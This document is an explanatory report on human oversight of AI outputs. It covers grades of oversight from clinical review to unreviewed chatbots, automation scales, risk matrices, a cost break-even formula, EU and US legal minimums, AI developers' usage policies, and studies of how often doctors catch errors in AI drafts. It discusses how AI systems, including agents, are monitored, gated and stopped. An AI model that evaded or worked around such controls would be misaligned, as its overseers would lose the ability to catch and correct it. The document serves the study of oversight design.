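# Human Oversight of AI Outputs, from Clinical Review to Unsupervised Customer-Service Chatbots

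## What human oversight of AI outputs means, and its grades

Human oversight of AI outputs means that people check what an AI system produces in everyday use, and correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. Organisations do this in very different ways. A hospital may have a radiologist read and sign every report an AI system drafts, while a retailer may let a chatbot answer thousands of customers with no employee reading the replies. Between these extremes, someone may watch the system run, read a sample of its work a week later, or see only the cases the software flagged as doubtful. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, but researchers still disagree about which of these practices count as human oversight.

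### Outputs, decisions and reviewers

An output is whatever the system produces, such as a risk score, a drafted paragraph, a recommendation, or a reply in a chat window. A decision based on an output is a further step that affects someone, as when an insurer refuses to pay a claim that its software scored as suspicious. Often a person takes that step. Sometimes there is no separate step, as when a chatbot's reply takes effect as soon as the customer acts on it. The distinction between outputs and decisions has also come up in court. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper that sorts the ways people take part in running AI systems, cites the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score can already count as an automated decision.

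A reviewer is a person whose job includes checking outputs. A customer who spots a mistake is not a reviewer, though their complaint may prompt a reviewer to check the output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. All three elements have to be present, and one can exist without the others. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had formal authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS they also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines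 on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Although a person formally oversaw every classification, the advisers struggled to evaluate the outputs and, in some offices, could not change them.

Putting a person at the end of the process does not by itself ensure adequate oversight. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to oversee it as if it ran on its own.

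The EDPS discusses only real-time oversight, because a reviewer can then still intervene before the output takes effect. This focus makes sense for an arrest or a drug dose, but it leaves out checks made afterward, which may be the only ones a high-volume service has.

### Four grades

A grade of oversight describes when a person checks an AI's outputs, what share of the outputs they check, and what they can change. Most arrangements fall into one of four grades.

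Under *review before use*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. In *live monitoring*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. In *review afterwards*, someone checks all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect, so correcting an output means undoing its effects. In *unreviewed operation*, nobody routinely checks individual outputs, although people may still test the system, limit what it can do and audit its results in bulk.

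Baum and Laux distinguish review before use from live monitoring by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process needs the person's approval, no output is released, and they call this a gate. If the person can only veto or modify the output, it goes ahead, and they call this a switch. For example, one refund system might need a supervisor's approval, while another issues the refund unless the supervisor cancels it within ten minutes. The two screens might look almost the same, but if the supervisor goes to lunch, customers are left waiting under the first system and refunds go out unchecked under the second.

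For Baum and Laux, a check happens before use if the person can intervene before the output takes effect. A claims office that holds the day's decisions until someone reviews them in the evening is still checking before use, despite the delay.

A grade also applies to a kind of output rather than to a whole product. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to object. Likewise, a chatbot could answer questions about opening hours without review but need an employee's approval for any refund above a set amount. In *selective review*, a rule like this, usually a score threshold, sends some outputs to a person and releases the rest, so one system combines two grades.

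### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers more often speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to review before use, "on the loop" to live monitoring and "out of the loop" to unreviewed operation.

Sources disagree on how to classify human review that happens after the fact. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, list "human-after-the-loop" as a separate category. Baum and Laux count periodic log review as a delayed form of on-the-loop work, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classifies its own setting the same way. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score the risk of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) that companies build for themselves. Their highest autonomy tier includes fully autonomous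 operation with no real-time oversight, so an agent whose logs someone reads weekly would presumably fall there, more or less out of the loop.

"Human in the loop" is ambiguous partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three separate fields. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorises consequential actions. Machine-learning researchers used it for people whose interactions supply material for further training. These meanings are now mixed. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply the phrase both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Only the manager is in a position to check a decision about a person, and may never do so.

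Among practitioners, the labels "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" can reflect how far people trust a system as much as where a person stands in the process. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that nearly all interviewees agreed that in-the-loop is the current default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop later. One interviewee from the energy industry talked of building up confidence and then incrementally releasing the human.

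### From ten levels to five roles

The idea that a machine's independence comes in degrees long predates current AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation, from a person working unaided to a computer acting alone. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. He added that the scale was never intended as design guidance, though many critics faulted it for failing to provide any.

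Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assign separate levels of automation to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One number is therefore not enough to describe a system. Software that finds a suspected bleed on a head scan and leaves everything else to the doctor would score high on analysis and very low on action.

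A recent descendant deals with AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A *collaborator* plans and works alongside it, and can take over any part.
- A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
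- An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues run the same request, for an analysis of generative AI's economic impact in the United States, through all five levels while keeping the model and its tools constant. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, since developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended on an easy task.

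Their scale measures the involvement of the "user", the person or AI system that issues the initial request, rather than oversight of the output. In a shop's chat window, the user is the customer. A customer who goes back and forth with a chatbot may look quite involved on this scale even if nobody reviews the chatbot's answers, and the retailer's staff, who are responsible for those answers, do not appear on it.

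### What a single scale leaves out

The main complaint about all such ladders is that they combine several facts into one grade. Suppose one insurer's adjusters read 5% of the software's decisions before they go out and can rewrite any of them, while another insurer's reviewers read every decision a week later but can only log the errors they find. The first insurer reviews decisions earlier and has more power to intervene, but the second checks a larger share, so it is not obvious which has more oversight.

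Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage by detection by remediation as a simple metric when nothing better exists. Suppose that reviewers at both insurers notice 60% of the errors in front of them, and that errors are as common inside the 5% sample as outside it. The first insurer then corrects 0.05 × 0.60 × 1.00, or 3%, of all its errors. The second corrects none of its errors because its remediation factor is zero, but it finds 60% of them and could use that knowledge to fix the software. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows why a customer and an engineer might reasonably rank the two insurers in opposite order.

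Baum and Laux object instead that the old scale ranks levels by degree and so obscures a change in kind. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. This is only one step out of ten on the scale, but it changes oversight from a gate to a switch. Manheim and Homewood, reviewing earlier criticism, blame the picture of a single loop that people stand inside or outside. That picture covers who decides and who acts, but most of the reported failures concern whether the person understood the situation.

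Some human-factors researchers would drop the levels altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the framework predicts performance well enough to guide the design of highly automated systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, offers a fairly modest defence, arguing that a refined version of the model can meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

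A more persuasive one comes from people who separate the dimensions and keep the scale as a summary. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines four dimensions of authority and builds five levels from them. Liu and colleagues keep Feng's five levels but also score twelve dimensions separately, including how reversible an action is and how many people it could harm. A high score on any one dimension puts the whole system in the top risk tier. Anyone who doubts a level can then look up what went into it. That seems enough to justify keeping scales for sorting and comparing systems, but it does not answer Jamieson and Skraaning, whose doubt was about prediction.

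### Oversight, control and the three layers

Single scales also mix oversight with control. Manheim and Homewood borrow the distinction from the literature on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. For AI, control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. For a chatbot, control includes standing instructions that keep it off medical topics, and oversight includes a manager reading last month's complaints about it.

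On this account, approving each output counts as control rather than oversight. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They treat an approver as a component of the process, and hold that somebody who routinely clicks "approve" oversees nothing. The EDPS, by contrast, treats the moment before an output takes effect as central to oversight. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, as a radiologist does when reading a draft critically before signing it. Manheim and Homewood also concede that the distinction between control and oversight depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Quality control on an automated factory line counts as outside oversight if the system is only the line, but as a human in the loop if the system includes the inspectors.

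In practice, an AI system still needs both control and oversight, because someone has to notice when its limits were badly chosen and have the means to stop the failures they report.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by dividing oversight into layers according to what a person can act on. In the real-time layer, someone halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, people watch many outputs and change the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice that accuracy is drifting and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital officer orders retraining because of patient reports. The second imaginary insurer above has no real-time layer, but it has some of what a good systemic layer needs.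 Poland's employment service had a real-time layer only in name, and a systemic reviewer might have noticed how hard the advisers found it to override anything.

### Four systems compared

The table below gives one plausible arrangement for each of four systems. Actual deployments vary, and only the radiology row follows a published example, the one from Gaube and colleagues.

| System | When a person checks | Share checked | What the reviewer can change | Route to a person |
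|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted radiology report | Before the report takes effect | All | Any finding or wording | Patient asks the treating doctor |
| AI prescription renewal, after doctors have stopped approving each one | After the renewal | A sample | Later renewals and the patient's further treatment | Patient or pharmacist contacts a clinician |
| Insurance claim decision, where software pays simple claims and refers proposed refusals | Before a refusal; no check before a payment | Proposed refusals only | The decision itself | Claimant appeals |
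| Retail chatbot | No routine check | None | No single reply; staff can change its instructions and limits | Customer asks for an employee |

The insurance row would be hard to place in any ranking of oversight, since it involves review before use for some customers and unreviewed operation for others. The prescription row shows oversight at only one point in time, because a pilot may begin with a doctor approving every renewal and loosen that check as results come in.

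In the chatbot row, nobody reviews individual replies, but the customer can still reach an employee. A system can also have review without appeal, as when an insurer has an adjuster approve every refusal but gives the claimant nobody to contact. Manheim and Homewood class the ability to appeal an automated judgment to a human reviewer as a remedial form of oversight, along with correcting wrong decisions after the event. Unlike the other checks in the table, an appeal is started by the person affected. A reviewer who draws a random sample sees errors roughly in proportion to how often they occur, whereas an employee who takes complaints sees only the errors that a customer noticed and thought worth pursuing. If a chatbot confidently gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat, the customer has no reason to ask for an employee until the shop refuses the coat. A retailer that counts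 these requests therefore learns little about how often its chatbot is wrong.

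## What decides how much oversight a system gets

Under most published frameworks, the more harm an error could do, the more closely a person should check the output. Organisations also weigh how many outputs there are, what reviewers cost and who pays for mistakes. In some fields, a law or the AI developer's terms of use set a minimum level of oversight.

### The error itself

Severity is the harm one wrong output does. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours sends a customer to a closed shop, while a wrong dose on a prescription can kill. The harm also depends on how much weight people give the output. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) calls this weight the system's influence and rates it separately. A suggested dose that a doctor compares with blood results and a guideline has less influence than one that goes straight to the pharmacy.

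Probability means how often the system errs where people use it. A developer's test results may not carry over to a hospital with older scanners or a shop with unusual return rules.

Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error before it does harm, and it can depend on whom the error favors. Claimants will probably complain if an insurer wrongly refuses their claim, but they have no reason to if it overpays them. Reviewers' time seems best spent on errors that customers cannot spot, but only if the reviewers have information the customers lack. An employee who reads a chatbot's reply about return deadlines without looking up the shop's policy will also miss a wrong date.

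How much oversight a system gets also depends on how easily people can undo its outputs. A shop can cancel a mistaken refund the next day, but nobody can take back an email containing someone's medical results. When an output is easy to undo, review afterwards may be enough. Designers can also make actions easier to undo. In a report on AI agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a single unit. Reversible actions still need someone to check them in time, because people can't undo an error they haven't noticed.

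### Volume, reviewers and liability

Reading 100,000 outputs at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three people. Ten million would take about 300 people a year. Bengio and colleagues conclude that humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of actions. High volume can also make each check worse. In submissions to a US government consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which users who see many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking.

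The supply of qualified reviewers also limits oversight. A retailer can fairly quickly train an employee to check refunds, but a hospital needs radiologists to check radiology reports. In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a paper on the AI Act in health care, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) accept that checking every output is not always practical. They propose oversight in proportion to the possible harm to patients, with clinicians verifying outputs used for diagnosis, triage and treatment.

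Liability affects which losses an organisation considers when it chooses a grade of oversight. A company has much more reason to pay for review if it must compensate customers for its chatbot's mistakes than if it can leave them with the loss. Liability for AI agents is unsettled, and Bengio and colleagues describe methods for pricing failures and attributing responsibility as still nascent. Liability can also give an organisation the wrong reason to add a reviewer. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the worry that a human in the loop becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they had little means of preventing.

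### How a risk matrix produces a grade

A risk matrix is a grid that turns two or more ratings into a risk level. Kandikatla and Radeljić adapt their matrix from an engineering standard for medical devices. One axis is the system's influence, and the other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which includes severity, probability and detectability.

| Influence of the system | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
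|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

The level determines the form of oversight. At the high level, a person keeps authority over every decision and can suspend the system's use, which Kandikatla and Radeljić call human-in-command. Medium and medium-high systems get review before use, and lower-level systems get live monitoring. They rate loan approval high on both influence and consequence, so a loan officer decides. Software that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so a counsellor reviews its predictions before acting. They rate appointment scheduling low-medium, so it runs under live monitoring.

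Kandikatla and Radeljić give no formula for combining severity, probability and detectability into one consequence rating. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Errors that are harder to notice get a higher detectability score. Suppose a clinic scores a wrong dose in an AI-drafted discharge letter 9 for severity, 2 for probability and 8 for detectability, for a total of 144. A wrongly booked appointment gets 3, 4 and 2, for a total of 24. If the clinic counts anything above 100 as high consequence and anything below 40 as low, the letters need a doctor's decision and the bookings need only monitoring. If a pharmacist already checks every dose, the detectability score for the letters might fall from 8 to 3, which would lower the total to 54 and make them medium consequence.

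Multiplying the scores can rank a fatal error below a minor one. A fatal error that is very rare and fairly easy to notice might score 10 × 1 × 2, or 20, which is less than the wrong appointment. Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting one high score put an agent in their top tier. An agent that scores 1 out of 3 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility averages only 1.17 but is still in the top tier. The drawback is that any public-facing agent scores 3 for the scale of potential harm, so one that only gives opening hours is in the top tier with one that moves money.

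Matrices are also less exact than they look. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign credit approval to review before use in one passage and to human-in-command in their worked example, and they place their medium level under both review before use and live monitoring. They also want a person to confirm or control a self-driving car's collision avoidance, though there may be no time to confirm anything. A high risk rating is a reason to want a human check, but where one isn't feasible, as in emergency braking, the system needs testing and built-in limits instead.

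### Approval by action in the Singapore Consensus

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for human decisions at defined points, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. This approach rates each action separately, whereas a matrix usually rates the whole system. They cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by users.

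An agent that handles refunds could look up orders freely and issue a $20 refund that an employee checks later. A $2,000 refund would need approval first because more money is at stake, and so would deleting a customer's account, because nobody can restore it. If the agent issued 300 small refunds in an hour, it should be stopped, even though each refund would be harmless on its own. Sensitive settings can also call for oversight, even when an action is easy to undo. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, required the user to watch it on sites such as email.

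Bengio and colleagues would let deployers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. They draw mainly on governance frameworks and developers' accounts of their own products, and they call for further research into where these practices hold up in real use. They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. This looks like a shift from review before use to live monitoring, which a count of approvals alone would miss.

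### A break-even sum for a whole deployment

None of these schemes shows whether review is worth its cost. Suppose a company expects its system to produce 100,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, and each review costs $4. Assume also that reviewers catch 70% of errors, although measured rates vary a good deal between tasks. Without review, 2,000 wrong outputs take effect. Reviewing everything costs $400,000 and stops 1,400 of them, or about $286 per error stopped. Full review is therefore worth its cost only if the average error costs more than that.

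More generally, review pays when

L > c / (p × d)

where L is the average cost of an error, c the cost of one review, p the share of outputs that are wrong and d the catch rate. Here that gives 4 / (0.02 × 0.70), which is again about $286.

The number of outputs does not appear in the formula because the costs and benefits of review both grow in proportion to it. High volume is therefore a reason to review less only when there are too few reviewers or they start to tire. Checking a random 5% has the same break-even point, since it costs $20,000 and stops about 70 errors. Below that point, a sample may still be worthwhile because the company can use it to estimate how often the system fails. A rule that selects doubtful outputs can catch more errors per check than random sampling.

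The break-even cost depends heavily on the assumptions. If reviewers catch only 35% of errors, it doubles to $571. If the system improves and only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, it rises to about $1,143, so a better system makes full review harder to justify even though each remaining error does as much harm as before. Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, they add 980 errors, which leaves a net reduction of only 420 and raises the break-even cost to about $952.

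The calculation also depends on whose costs it includes. When an insurer wrongly refuses a $3,000 treatment, the patient pays or goes without, and the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so the insurer may count the error as a saving. Fines and damages can add some of the patient's loss to the insurer's costs. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), gives the maximum fine for breaching the Act's high-risk duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

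Weighing the cost of review against the expected harm doesn't account well for rights, even when the harm includes everyone's losses. A tenant facing eviction may have a right to a fair decision even if the review costs more than the expected harm.

Rare disasters are a different problem because they may be missing from the company's data. Suppose one output in 100,000, on average, causes a $20 million loss and every other error costs $50. An average error then costs about $10,000, far above the break-even point. But there is a 37% chance that the first 100,000 outputs include no disaster. A company relying on that record would put the cost of an error at $50 and conclude that review was not worth its cost.

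### Legal minimums

The EU's AI Act sets minimum oversight requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit assessment and, according to Dennstädt and colleagues, most clinical AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, as of July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match each system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, and must stay aware of automation bias.

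Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, so live monitoring could satisfy it for many systems. It is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

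These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

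In the United States, whether medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on whether a human can review its output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

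The fourth condition can be met if a doctor is able to check the reasoning, even if the doctor never does. Image software, such as a program that looks for bleeding on a head scan, is a device even if a radiologist examines every scan from scratch.

Some US states go further for health insurance by specifying who must make a decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment. These laws mainly target refusals, so an insurer can often still let software approve routine requests. State insurance law also generally does not apply to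 employers that pay for their workers' health care directly, so many Americans lack these protections.

### What AI developers require of their customers

Companies that build on a commercial AI model also have to accept its developer's usage policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require a person to be involved in high-stakes uses, but they differ on what that person must do.

| | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) | Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* |
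|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including medicine, insurance, credit and employment | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas, with 12 examples | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains, with seven examples |
| Which deployers | Anyone who uses the products for such recommendations | Anyone who uses the services | Anyone subject to the policy |
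| What review | A qualified person reviews the output before use and can change it | "Human review" | "Human supervision" |
| Decisions in the person's favour | Exempt in four situations | No stated exemption | Outside the rule if they do no material harm |

Anthropic's rule is the most detailed. A qualified person must meaningfully review an AI recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. The rule doesn't cover general information, so a chatbot may explain how a tax deduction works without review, but a qualified person must review its advice to a particular customer on what to claim.

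Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation, so it appears to include a claims department whose customers never see the model's output.

OpenAI's version takes effect on 20 November 2026. It prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review but does not specify the reviewer's qualifications, when the review must happen or whether the reviewer can change the output. A separate rule requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional when someone offers an AI tool that gives tailored advice that requires a licence. OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* uses an even looser term, "human involvement", for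 its ChatGPT agent. Google's term, "human supervision", could arguably cover someone who watches a dashboard.

These differences matter for an insurer that lets software pay simple claims and refers proposed refusals to an adjuster. Under Anthropic's policy, full payments need no review where the law allows it, but partial payments do, because Anthropic does not count them as wholly favourable. A correct payment also seems to fall outside Google's rule. OpenAI's wording covers decisions that materially affect a person's interests, with no exception for favourable ones, so automatic payments might need a reviewer under its policy. All three companies can restrict what their customers do, but a developer that sees only the traffic to its model would struggle to tell whether an adjuster read a recommendation or accepted it without reading it.

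### Where cost or staffing set the grade

The claim that risk determines the level of oversight describes what should happen better than what does happen. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that costs and competing interests may shape oversight, and they offer their framework partly as a remedy. Several well-known cases suggest they are right.

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. Oversight fell because fewer reviewers were available, not because harmful videos had become less dangerous. Between April and June YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to 50%. Risk still influenced how YouTube adapted. It chose to remove too much rather than too little, and generally did not issue penalties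 for removals that nobody had reviewed.

A shortage of specialists had a similar effect on screening for diabetic eye disease, though with much better preparation. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician review the findings of AI that screens retinal images. In 2018, however, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It was meant to let primary-care clinics screen patients without an eye specialist on hand. It refers patients who test positive to a specialist and tells the rest to return in a year, so a missed case may go unnoticed for months. Loss of sight is a serious potential harm, but some patients would otherwise have had no screening at all, which a matrix that rates only the system's errors does not take into account.

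Cost can also weaken oversight without changing its formal grade. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. By ProPublica's figures, the reviews took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. The process still formally counted as review before use, because a doctor signed off every refusal. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures.

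## Checking every output before it is used

Review before use prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that an output is wrong. Some of the best evidence on how often reviewers notice errors comes from medicine. Doctors already sign reports and messages one at a time, and researchers have tested them on drafts with known mistakes.

### One X-ray report, from image to signature

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, uses an AI model to draft X-ray reports during ordinary clinical work. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a knee X-ray from a patient who has an artificial knee and is in pain.

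Once the images are ready, a server passes them to the model, along with one earlier X-ray for comparison and a few lines of text, including the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The model typically takes three seconds to write its findings and a conclusion. In the knee example, it reports no fracture, an artificial joint in the expected position, and possible loose fragments at the back of the knee. The conclusion covers only the artificial joint, which shows no acute complication. A radiologist who suspects that the fragments are causing the pain has to add them to the conclusion.

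The radiologist opens the case in the hospital's usual reporting software, which shows the images and clinical history and takes dictation. The draft appears in a template that the radiologist can select. The draft is available within seconds of the scan, so the radiologist can read it before studying the image. It is not clear how this affects the radiologist's reading of the image. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a study from the university hospital in Aachen, describes AI's influence on how radiologists analyse images as an open question.

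The radiologist can change any word of the draft. Huang and colleagues compare the task to correcting a trainee's report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes narrowing the model's role so that it drafts conclusions only from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence such as a measurement. The software would also show where each passage came from and flag unsupported claims. With the knee X-ray, the radiologist could then check the sentence about fragments against its source.

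A database at Northwestern records every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Huang and colleagues used these records to count the edits. On a typical chest X-ray, radiologists changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 that the model had written. The figure was 63 for other parts of the body. Most radiologists evidently did more than sign the drafts, but the counts don't separate corrected errors from changes of style.

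After the radiologist signs, the report goes to the doctors treating the patient. Anyone who finds a mistake later has to ask for an addendum, a note attached to the finished report. The radiologist is generally responsible for the whole text, including the sentences the model wrote. It is less clear how much legal liability the hospital or the developer shares.

Some hospitals have more than one doctor check a model's draft. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited drafts from a model called Janus-Pro-CXR, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. Juniors with drafts scored 4.27 on a peer-review scale, compared with 4.09 for those without. The drafts seem to help less experienced doctors a little, though the scores don't measure how many of the model's errors either radiologist removed.

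### What the Northwestern study measured

Huang and colleagues analysed 23,960 X-rays. The same radiologists had reported half of them with an AI draft and the other half before they first used the model. Both halves contained the same proportion of chest X-rays. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. A comparison group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no such change, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not assign the drafts at random, and at most 27 radiologists used them. Several of the researchers also reported patent applications.

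The 29 seconds saved could have come from dictating less, which is harmless, or from looking at the image for less time, which may not be. The researchers couldn't tell which from the timing data, so they also looked at the quality of the finished reports.

Radiologists graded 800 reports for clinical accuracy without knowing which had started as AI drafts. The grades did not differ significantly between those reports and the rest. This is the study's best evidence on safety, but the graders agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of the reports, and that much disagreement could hide a small effect.

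Huang and colleagues also counted addenda that corrected errors. They found 17 among the 11,980 reports written with drafts (0.14%) and 16 among the 11,980 written without them (0.13%). They take the similar rates as a sign that quality did not change.

Equal addendum rates are weak evidence that radiologists caught the model's errors, because an addendum appears only when someone later notices a mistake and thinks it worth correcting. Suppose 2% of the reports written without drafts, about 240, contained a real error. Then only one error in 15 led to an addendum. If the drafts had raised the error rate to 2.5%, another 60 patients would have received a wrong report, but at the same rate of discovery there would have been only four more addenda. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size, since with 16 addenda in one group, the other would have needed about 30 for a statistically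 significant difference.

The totals could also hide opposite effects. A draft might remind one radiologist of a finding she would have missed and lead another to sign a mistake he wouldn't have made. Most importantly, nobody counted how many drafts were wrong, so the catch rate is unknown. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the drafts.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online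 to judge the risk posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell when the score was wrong.

These experiments used a single rating or score, whereas current models write whole paragraphs. Biro and colleagues tested doctors on such text in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for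 a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-generated drafts caught about one third of the errors on average. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, so a hospital that asks its doctors whether review is working may get a misleading answer.

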